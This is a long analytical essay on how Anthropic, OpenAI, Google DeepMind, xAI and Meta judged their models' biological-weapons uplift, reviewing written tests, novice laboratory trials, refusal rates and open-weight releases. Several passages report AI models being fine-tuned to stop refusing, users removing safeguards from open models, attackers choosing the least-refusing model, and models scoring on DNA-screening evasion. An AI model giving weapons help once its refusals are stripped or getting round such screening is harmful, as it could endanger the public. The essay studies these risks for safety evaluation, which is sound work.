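OpenAI certainly had that incentive, but if it had wanted only to reassure people, it could have left out the footnote reporting that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if tested alone. Journalists quickly found the footnote. One news report, quoted in *OpenAI says there's only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons*, said it meant that all participants had gained a significant advantage, which was more than OpenAI had written.

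Commercial interest does little to explain why the companies moved from reassuring statements to alarming ones in 2025, because it could explain either equally well. A warning that a model may be dangerous also advertises how capable it is. Publicity could have affected the decisions, and internal records might show that it did, but the public evidence does not.

Competition would more naturally push a company to weaken its safeguards, because safeguards cost money and annoy customers. Anthropic and OpenAI both anticipated this in their policies. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical reading of the October 2024 revision, points to a footnote under which Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a similar clause.

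Anthropic's decision may still have made OpenAI's easier, by showing that a company could release a model with such a warning and keep its customers. OpenAI acknowledged modelling some of its procedures on Anthropic's, including the reports its advisory group reviews. But OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of High in February 2025, three months before Anthropic acted, so it was not simply following a rival. SecureBio and Signature Science also worked on biological tests for both companies, and similar evidence from the same specialists could have led both companies to similar conclusions within eight weeks.

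## Does a better written plan mean more danger in a laboratory?

Anthropic and OpenAI based their 2025 decisions mostly on written evidence: test answers, plans that specialists graded against a rubric, and experts' impressions after hours of questioning a model. Two critiques published on consecutive days in June 2025 differed on whether this kind of evidence overstated or understated the danger. According to one, written tests can't show whether an amateur could make a weapon, because they leave out the physical work. According to the other, the physical work is less of an obstacle than developers assumed, so a model that can explain it well is already dangerous. Researchers have since compared novices with and without language models in a laboratory, and the results give some support to both critiques.

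### What written tests leave out

Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biological evaluations of eight developers in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Question sets with fixed answers and automatic marking made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg thought a low score on these sets was good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score was "highly ambiguous". They rated the Virology Capabilities Test as the most informative of the commonly used tests because it targets practical know-how. They had less faith in ProtocolQA because a real attacker could look up the correct protocol.

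Anthropic's planning trial with Claude Opus 4 came closer to what an attacker would do, but outsiders can't see the rubric. Ho and Berg accepted that some details are too dangerous to publish, but doubted that this explained every omission, such as the range of possible scores. They also pointed out that a developer has an incentive to test or report too little.

Their more basic objection was that the published evaluations barely covered two physical obstacles. One is somatic tacit knowledge, the skill of hand and eye acquired by practice. The other is access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up in secret.

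Ho and Berg criticized the evidence Anthropic relied on but still concluded that the company was "largely justified" in applying ASL-3. Virologists did not seem to regard manual skill as much more important than the other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories. The tests had made the danger plausible, and nothing had ruled it out.

### The argument that tacit knowledge is overrated

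Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, argued that the people who assess models had wrongly assumed that making a biological weapon requires skills nobody can put into words, and had relied on benchmarks that missed how a model can help both beginners and people with some skill. RAND, whose own red-team study had been more reassuring, published the final version in December as *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which warned that flawed assessments "may create a false sense of security".

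Brent and McKelvey argued from counterexamples. A Norwegian ultranationalist with no formal expertise did the difficult chemistry needed to make explosives in 2011, and scientists have described in writing how to construct pathogens. Brent and McKelvey used these cases to list the "elements of success" in a technical project, such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures, and argued that a language model can describe them all in words. They then questioned three models from 2024 and judged that each could accurately guide a user through demanding laboratory virology. If they are right, a developer that relies on tacit knowledge as a barrier will recognise the danger too late. They thought it might already be too late for better benchmarks to help much.

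The Norwegian case shows that a determined amateur can master hard technical work without a teacher. But Brent and McKelvey chose it because the man succeeded, so it can't show how many others would fail. His work was also chemistry, which is different from keeping living cells healthy. Their test of the models is also limited, because they judged the written instructions and no beginner tried to follow them at a bench.

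The two critiques imply different laboratory results. Most beginners should fail even with a good adviser if manual skill is the main barrier, but many should succeed, perhaps even without a model, if its importance is overrated.

### A pilot in which everyone did well

Anthropic's small laboratory pilot in 2024 was an early test of these expectations. Its eight participants showed no sign of uplift, but Anthropic reported that all of them, including the control group with only the internet, "did surprisingly well on all tasks". This left the model little room to improve on the control group's results, so the pilot could hardly have found uplift.

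Anthropic concluded instead that tacit knowledge might be less of a bottleneck than many had suggested. That seems reasonable for basic laboratory work, but the pilot's tasks were fairly basic. To study harder tasks, Anthropic co-sponsored a larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics.

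### 153 novices at the bench

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the larger trial from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most earlier hands-on studies were small pilots or ran for a much shorter time.

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates. Half came from biological subjects and about a third from other scientific or technical ones, and nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. That makes them close to the novices described in the developers' thresholds. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. They were then randomly split into a group of 76 with only the internet and a group of 77 that also had models.

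The second group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, o3 and, after its release in August, GPT-5. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the results reflect their ability better than OpenAI's quizzes for ChatGPT agent did, which OpenAI ran with the product's safeguards on.

Participants worked alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The organisers gave them a goal for each task but no instructions, and made them choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Participants could try each task as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions. The organisers kept the tasks separate so that nobody carried out a complete procedure. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used a model.

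Hong and colleagues' preregistered main outcome was the share of people who completed all three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models completed all three, compared with five people without them. The table shows this result and the results for each task. Some of the percentages are calculated from the published differences and ratios.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) | p-value |
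|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.759 |
| Measuring liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.329 |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.752 |
| Producing the virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.290 |

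The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in cell growing came closest. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at it, compared with 62.5% of those without (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks separately, and this result would not have met the Bonferroni threshold for four tasks, about 0.0125. People with models also finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner on average.

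The models made a more consistent difference to how far people got. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models reached each step, except the last step of assembling DNA.

The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, which helped pay for the trial, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. But an independent statistician randomly assigned participants to groups, and Hong and colleagues wrote the analysis code before they learned who was in which group. These steps would have made it hard for a funder to influence the main result.

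### How much help the trial could have missed

Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. Subject specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks were much harder than expected, so the main result depends on the nine people who completed them.

So few people succeeded that a small change could have reversed the order of the groups. In the model group, 14 people produced the virus, but only four of them also completed the other two core tasks. If three more had done so, the model group would have been ahead, 9.1% to 6.6%.

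The trial could also have missed a worrying effect. It was nearly too hard to reveal uplift, whereas Anthropic's pilot had been too easy. The researchers calculated that if the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If the models had tripled the odds, raising the completion rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

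Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that accounted for differences in people's ability. They estimated that access to language models makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than one registered in advance. The estimate is still the most informative one they published, because it doesn't depend on the results of just nine people.

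Anthropic had treated a fivefold gain as the danger point for a real-world trial. The upper ends of both intervals, for the core tasks and for a typical task, are about half that. By this standard, the trial is fairly good evidence against very large uplift in the laboratory from the models of mid-2025.

However, modest gains can multiply over a long project. If someone had to complete three independent tasks, a gain of 1.42 times on each would make completing all three

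1.42³ ≈ 2.9

times as likely. In this trial, the combined analysis gave only 1.32 for the three core tasks together, perhaps because the models helped so little with assembling DNA.

### Novices at a computer

Beginners gained far more from similar models when they did all the work on a computer. Zhang and colleagues, from SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI, gave novices eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered the shorter questions, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did the longer tasks, which took up to 13 hours. Average accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with models.

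Zhang and colleagues describe this as being "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The figure appears to be a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Multiplying the control group's odds by 4.16 gives

(0.05 / 0.95) × 4.16 ≈ 0.22,

which corresponds to an accuracy of about 18%. Accuracy itself therefore rose about three and a half times, which is still a large gain.

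On SecureBio's test about human pathogens, novices' scores rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, while experts using the internet scored 31.0%. Novices also outscored experts on two of the three other tests with an expert comparison. The largest gain was on a task about designing DNA fragments, where the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.78.

Models gave no advantage on only one set of tasks, a long virology exercise in which people scored 0.58 without models and 0.53 with them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the advantage disappeared because they had given every participant the main published paper on the subject. If so, much of the help models gave on other tasks was in finding the right source or substituting for it. But the organisers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result is only weak evidence for this.

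Zhang and colleagues also reported that 89.6% of participants with access to models did not indicate any difficulty with the safeguards. They concluded that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. The study doesn't support that conclusion for the protections of 2025, because most of the models in it had none of the new filters. Opus 4 became available halfway through the study, and only 11% of participants used it.

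The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a similar gain in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Non-experts with leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with people using only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). The success rate with a model depends on the rate without one. If 10% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, the figure with a model would be 34%. If half had, it would be 82%.

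The institute also tested selected model-written protocols in a laboratory and confirmed that they were feasible. This is useful evidence because it connects a written score to a physical result, but a beginner may still be unable to follow a sound protocol.

In its internal studies, the institute found that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The report does not give the number of participants or the results of a control group. Five people in Active Site's trial completed the core tasks without any model, so success with a model does not by itself show uplift. Heavier users may also succeed more often because they are more persistent. In Active Site's trial, people who used models more had somewhat better odds of growing cells, but the estimate was too uncertain to show a link.

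### Why written gains may not reach the bench

Part of the difference comes from what researchers counted. A written score goes up whenever someone gets one more part right, but an experiment fails if any essential step fails. In Anthropic's earlier planning trial, people using Opus 4 also scored much higher, but every plan had a critical failure. In the laboratory, people with models got further through the steps, but few finished.

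Novices also get less out of a model than it can offer. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, models usually did better alone than novices did with them, on the Virology Capabilities Test and on other tests. A novice may not know what to ask or which answer to reject. When participants with models said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. A mistake that loses one question on a test can waste days of work in a laboratory.

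Active Site's participants made a serious effort, sending the models an average of 23 messages a day. Even so, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model work out what had gone wrong. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

Some skills are also easier to learn by watching. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach sterile technique or how healthy cells look better than a written conversation does.

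But the results for the separate tasks don't fit the idea that manual skill was the main barrier. Growing cells depends heavily on practical technique and visual judgment, and more than half of the internet group taught themselves to do it. Models also seemed to help most on this task. Assembling DNA depends much more on working out the right sequences and reagents, which people can do at a computer, but the models often gave wrong answers on that task. People with models requested their first materials sooner but did not get the right ones any more often.

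This supports Brent and McKelvey's view that people overrate tacit knowledge, at least for one important technique. It counts against their stronger claim that the models of 2024 could already guide motivated users to develop a weapon. Active Site's participants had better models, a working laboratory and eight weeks, and the models still misled them on one of the core tasks.

The high scores for DNA fragment design in Zhang and colleagues' trial seem to contradict this, but their participants could program, and each typically worked on one self-contained problem. The models of 2025 may have had much of the necessary ability, while Active Site's novices lacked the skill to use it.

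The length of the trial may also matter. Participants had 156 hours of work, about four working weeks, and were not supposed to study the subject outside the sessions, while Anthropic's hypothetical novice has up to a year. However, the organisers provided a laboratory, materials and safety training, and simplified some of the tasks. Ho and Berg had warned of both problems before the trial began. A laboratory study may overestimate uplift if it supplies what an attacker would struggle to get, and underestimate it if it is too short or its participants are less determined than an attacker.

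### What the trial means for the decisions of 2025

Both companies had made their decisions before the trial ended, so neither could have used these results. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that the outcome surprised most specialists and forecasters, and that several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat. The author concluded that the risk was probably lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks alone.

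Anthropic would probably still have lacked a good case for ASL-2 if it had known the trial's results. It had to show that Opus 4 was far enough from giving significant help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" a weapon. The trial is reassuring about part of the work of producing one, but it left out obtaining materials. Anthropic's planning trial had covered that step, with more worrying results.

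OpenAI's position would have changed more. Its High threshold requires that a model *enable* novices to create a threat. Completion rates were 5.2% with models and 6.6% without them, so there was no sign that the models enabled people who would otherwise have failed. OpenAI could reasonably have argued that its mid-2025 models were still below High, although the trial's published list of models does not include ChatGPT agent. But the trial would usually have missed a doubling of the odds, so it could not have ruled out that the models had reached High, and OpenAI had claimed only to be taking a precaution.

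A developer also can't get evidence like this in time for a normal release, and would often have replaced the model by the time the results arrived. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. METR noted that the cost was comparable to that of a major biology benchmark, and considered skilled staff the greater constraint.

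METR therefore recommended that companies build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, and that researchers run large trials perhaps twice a year to check whether the cheaper written tests are still informative. Companies could then tighten their safeguards if a trial gave a bad result. This is sensible for a model that a company runs on its own computers, where a few months at somewhat higher risk may be tolerable, but it doesn't work for a release that the company can't take back.

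The null result is therefore weak evidence that the precautions were a mistake. It would have been a much bigger problem for Anthropic and OpenAI if they had claimed proof of serious uplift.

### Newer models and larger trials

The best models are now well ahead of those in Active Site's trial, and some of the improvement has been in the kind of work that held the trial's participants back. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. It gave them three computer-based biology tasks, including designing DNA fragments for assembly and writing code for laboratory robots. Every agent beat the median expert on all three. The agents did best where they could draw on published knowledge and well-documented protocols, and less well on a task that required new reasoning about biological data.

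If newer models removed the difficulty with assembling DNA, completion rates could rise sharply. If all 14 people in the model group who produced the virus had also completed the other core tasks, the group's completion rate would have been 18%, or 2.8 times that of the internet group, and the null result could have become a worrying one. This assumption is generous, because even with a perfect design, people would still have to do the physical assembly.

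Robots could reduce the need for manual skill, but only for people who have access to them. People are also getting better at using models, and developers are building tools that make models easier to use. METR considers it important that a trial measures the model and its users together, so the same model might give more help a year later, once people have learned to use it.

People with laboratory experience are a separate concern. The specialists who tried ChatGPT agent expected experienced users to benefit most, but Active Site deliberately excluded such users. METR urged researchers to start piloting trials with experts, though it acknowledged that these would be harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the research is new, and the work needs closer oversight.

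Researchers planning another trial with novices would at least have a better idea of how novices do without a model. METR gave the example of a future trial that found a gain of 15 percentage points. If 6.6% of novices completed the work without a model, researchers would need roughly 65 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gain that large, so a trial the size of Active Site's would be enough. To detect a doubling to 13.2%, they would need about 250 in each group.

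## Does one developer's caution matter if others release similar models?

The safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent only stop people who use those products. Someone blocked by Claude can try Gemini, Grok or Meta AI. They can also download an open-weight model, whose files anyone can copy, alter and run without the developer's filters. The effect of one company's caution therefore depends on what other developers decided about models of similar ability, and how soon.

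### Google DeepMind's precaution and its reversal

Ten weeks after Anthropic, Google DeepMind took much the same step. Its policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, defines "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm without safeguards. It also sets lower "alert thresholds", which indicate that a model may be close to a critical level. In 2025, a model would reach the first critical level for CBRN weapons if it gave a "low-resourced actor" significant help that substantially increased the actor's ability to cause mass casualties.

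Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (1 August 2025) reports that the model had reached the alert threshold and that the company could not rule out that it had reached the critical level. The company took "a precautionary approach" and released the model with monitoring, account bans and measures to block dangerous answers.

It reported no trial with novices. Eight internal and seven external experts tested the model, then estimated how much it would raise an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They thought the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. This judgment and the model's general ability were the main reasons for the alert. Outside testers found that the model still made mistakes that only an expert would notice.

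Google DeepMind revised its judgment in November, when its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) announced that later analysis had "confirmed that the CCL was not met" by Deep Think. Google DeepMind did not publish the analysis, so outsiders can't tell what resolved its doubts. Anthropic never announced a comparable conclusion about Opus 4.

It also placed the newer Gemini 3 Pro below the alert threshold, although that model scored significantly higher than Deep Think on LAB-Bench and about the same on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Since September, the critical level had required uplift that resulted in "additional expected harm at severe scale", which is harder to show than the significant assistance it had required before.

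The company also considered new evidence, the early results of a randomised laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories that the Frontier Model Forum coordinated. This appears to be the trial with 153 novices that Active Site later published. But the participants had used Gemini 2.5 Pro, not Gemini 3 Pro.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) also put the next model below the alert threshold. The company had described Gemini 3 Pro's information as "accurate and occasionally actionable". It called the new model's information "highly accurate and actionable", but still not novel or complete enough at critical stages. The company kept safeguards on both models, so judging them to be below the threshold made less difference to users than it might seem.

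### xAI and Meta

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, as Fortune (2025) noted at the time. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed on 20 August. Grok 4 scored 60% on the text-only part of the VCT through xAI's developer interface and 71% in the consumer product, and xAI acknowledged that its biology skills "significantly exceed human expert baselines". xAI nonetheless judged that Grok 4 presented a low risk overall.

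This conflicts with OpenAI's High label less than it appears to, because OpenAI labelled what its model could do without safeguards, while xAI described the risk that remained after it added filters for biological and chemical weapons. xAI also argued that a high score shows more ability to help with weapons, "not necessarily increased risk". That is reasonable, but xAI reported only benchmark scores, which cannot measure how much that ability increases risk.

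In April, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported broadly similar results in biology. By August, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gave a VCT score of 67.4% but placed the model below xAI's safety thresholds, "indicating limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor". Neither the card nor the CBRN section of xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) gives the thresholds. The conclusion also concerns people who already have training, while the other developers worry mainly about people with little training.

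Grok 4.6 would apparently exceed OpenAI's indicative thresholds for High on both the VCT (31%) and open-ended ProtocolQA (54%). It scored 79.6% on xAI's version of ProtocolQA. The two companies may have run the tests differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap on the VCT.

Meta, by contrast, moved toward a more restricted release. It had released the weights of Llama 3 after its 2024 trial found no significant uplift. In April 2026, its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* concluded that the new model had probably reached "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. Meta released Muse Spark inside its own assistant, Meta AI, with refusals and monitoring that it judged sufficient to reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

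In July, Meta kept the same designation and extended the safeguards to an interface for outside developers, according to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). In the report, "reaching" high risk means that Meta could not rule it out, so the designation was a precaution like the others, despite the firmer word.

| Developer and model | Date of judgment | Judgment on biology | Trial with people | Safeguards |
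|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | None by July 2025 | No assessment published | None | Users can remove them |
| xAI, Grok 4 | August 2025 | Above experts on tests; "low risk" overall | None reported | Topic filters |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Alert threshold reached; critical level not ruled out | None reported | Blocking, monitoring, bans |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Below High, even after worst-case training | None reported | Users can remove them |
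| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Below alert threshold | Early results from an outside trial of older models | Kept as a precaution |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Below alert threshold | No new trial reported | Kept |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | Similar to Grok 4 | None reported | Input filters |
| Meta, Muse Spark | April 2026 | Probably "high risk" before safeguards | None in its summary | Refusals, monitoring |
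| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | "High risk" before safeguards | None in its summary | The same, extended to developers |
| xAI, Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | Below xAI's thresholds | None reported | Refusals; filters on some products |

### Similar scores under different labels

Meta tested Muse Spark alongside two rivals, which makes it possible to compare the companies' judgments on the same tests.

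| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 49.7 | 49.5 | 46.9 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 55.7 | 63.0 | 64.3 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 54.4 | 51.9 | 48.0 |
| ProtocolQA | 87.3 | 77.5 | 89.9 |
| Developer's own judgment | Probably "high risk" | High | Below alert threshold |

No model leads on every test, and Gemini, which has the mildest label, leads on two of the four. The scores therefore don't explain the labels, but the developers' definitions partly do. Meta asks whether an unprotected model could "substantially contribute" to any of its threat scenarios, while Google DeepMind asks whether the model would add to the expected harm. A developer could reasonably answer yes to the first question and no to the second about the same model.

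The models also refuse at different rates. Meta reported that on BioTIER, a test of refusals in biology, its Muse Spark model refused 98.0% of requests, Claude Opus 4.6 95.4%, GPT-5.4 75.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 59.2%. Meta chose the test. A company that wants to help scientists may also have good reasons to refuse less often. But someone with bad intentions can use whichever model refuses least.

Suppose an attacker can choose among four equally capable models and has a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards on each, independently of the others. The chance of succeeding with at least one is

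1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%.

One developer's better safeguards reduce the total chance much more if its rivals adopt them too. If only one developer lowers the chance with its model to 1%, the total falls to 28%, but if all four do so, it falls to 4%.

### Open-weight models and gpt-oss

An open-weight model limits what other developers' caution can achieve, even if they all act together. The model's developer can't monitor or ban people who run it privately, and those users can train away its refusals. If a mistake is discovered after release, the developer can't recall the downloaded copies.

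DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, so anyone could download it. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) listed "None" for R1 under biological and chemical testing. Without a published assessment, outsiders had to find out for themselves whether R1 was dangerous after it was already available, though the lack of an assessment doesn't show that it was.

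OpenAI took a different approach when it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version, on 5 August 2025, less than three weeks after ChatGPT agent. Before the release, it tried to estimate the worst that a capable attacker could do with the larger model. It trained a copy to stop refusing requests and to perform as well as possible on biology tasks using web browsing. This is a much better test for an open-weight model than measuring the version the developer intends people to use.

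The altered model still did worse in biology than o3, which OpenAI had placed below High. OpenAI also found that existing open models scored nearly as well as the altered model on most of its biology tests, so the release would add little to what people could already download. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High even after this training.

The comparison with o3 offers limited reassurance, because OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High although it was only about as capable as o3. gpt-oss fell short of o3, so it was below the level at which OpenAI had begun to worry, but perhaps not far below. A developer might want a larger margin for a release that it can't withdraw.

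OpenAI's comparison with other open models also has a weakness if every developer of open models relies on the same argument. Each release may add little to the previous one, but these small gains can add up until the industry crosses the threshold, without any single release appearing to be the cause. OpenAI had warned that its own models could cross the threshold this way.

### How far open models trail

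The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that the best open models were roughly four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The estimate was for general ability, and the gap in biology could be larger or smaller.

Meta published a more direct comparison in April 2026. It tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open models on "bottlenecks", the steps most likely to stop someone from carrying out an attack.

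| Test | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Operational execution | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

The best open model scored six points higher than Muse Spark on biology, a difference that may be chance, and the same on execution. Muse Spark was not necessarily the strongest closed model at these tasks, but this comparison gives no sign that the best open model trailed it in biology. If Meta was right to treat Muse Spark as probably high risk without safeguards, at least one model that people could already download may have deserved the same label. The other two open models scored far lower, so how far open models lag behind closed ones depends heavily on which open model one measures.

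xAI suggests one reason why the lag can be short. It describes training a new model on the reasoning of a stronger one as a highly effective way to reproduce advanced abilities quickly and with much less computing power. A closed developer that prevents rivals from collecting its model's reasoning may therefore lengthen the lag as well as protect its own product.

### What a delay is worth

Sceptics argue that safeguards on a few models only postpone access. Once an open model can give the same help as Claude Opus 4, Opus 4's filters no longer stop anyone who knows how to run the open one from getting that help. In the meantime, the filters hinder scientists.

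This changes the earlier calculation, in which safeguards costing 1 unit removed half the risk of a 1,000-unit loss and were worthwhile if the probability of danger was above 0.2%. Now suppose that the danger would otherwise last five years, but an equally capable open model arrives after six months. The safeguards then remove half of the risk for a tenth of the time, or 5% in all, and the new threshold is

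1 / (0.05 × 1,000) = 2%.

In this example, the chance of serious uplift needed to justify the safeguards is ten times higher when others copy the model. A developer that saw a 5% chance should still apply them. If the open model were already available, the safeguards would remove almost none of the risk, and the threshold would be far higher.

The sceptical view, that one developer's caution makes little difference, is strongest if we consider only a fixed level of model ability. By the time open models match Opus 4, Anthropic has stronger models, whose safeguards still keep attackers some months behind. Whether that delay matters depends on how much extra help each new generation gives. An attacker must also find a suitable open model, pay for the computers to run it or rent access, and judge its answers. Many people who could misuse a chatbot would not manage these steps, although they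 become easier each year.

Supporters of delay argue that defenders can use the time. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, can check customers and compare orders with known dangerous sequences. If more of them do so before capable open models spread, the same model will give an attacker less practical help. Delay helps in this way only if somebody strengthens the defences, and six months is a short time to write a law or equip an industry. Models may also make screening less effective. On a test of evading DNA screening, Meta reported a score of 54.1 for Muse Spark and 63.2 for Muse Spark 1.1, less than three months apart.

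### Whether a public judgment sets a norm

A designation could also change what other companies do. In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* already described an "emerging consensus" among developers around thresholds for help to non-experts. Anthropic and OpenAI added a public example of what to do when it was unclear whether a model had reached such a threshold.

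Other developers then adopted similar rules. When Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a critical level, it now places the model in a formal category and applies safeguards. If Meta can't clear a model, it treats the model as high risk. xAI also added filters, but not a comparable designation. These changes are consistent with a norm spreading, but they are weak evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI caused the spread, because the companies were building similarly capable models at about the same time and faced some of the same legal pressure.

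The norm is weaker for showing that safeguards work. A critical commentary, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, found that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published reasonable plans and decent evidence of robustness, but not a complete case. It criticized Google DeepMind for disclosing almost nothing about its safeguards and xAI for not explaining what its "filters" were. Companies can therefore copy the cautious wording without having equally strong safeguards.

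Official bodies have accepted the cautious reasoning without deciding whether any of the models was dangerous. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, noted that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It described the size of the actual risk as uncertain. It also warned that safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove and that developers cannot recall these models after release.

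The European Union's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists CBRN weapons among the risks that signatories must assess. Signatories are also expected to set their own criteria for acceptable risk and include a safety margin for uncertainty. xAI takes its terms for these risks from the code and promises a safety margin. The code therefore supports acting before there is proof, but it lets each company choose its own threshold, and companies have chosen different ones.

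One provision of the code, which resembles the sceptical argument, exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than a model that anyone can download. Guarding the weights of the weaker model would achieve little, but the provision also means that each strong open release can reduce what other developers have to protect.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow their methods for assessing catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons. They must also summarise these assessments when they release a new frontier model, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the law does not stop a company from releasing a model that crosses the company's own biological threshold. Nor does it set a common threshold, so two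 developers could comply while giving opposite labels to models with the same test scores.
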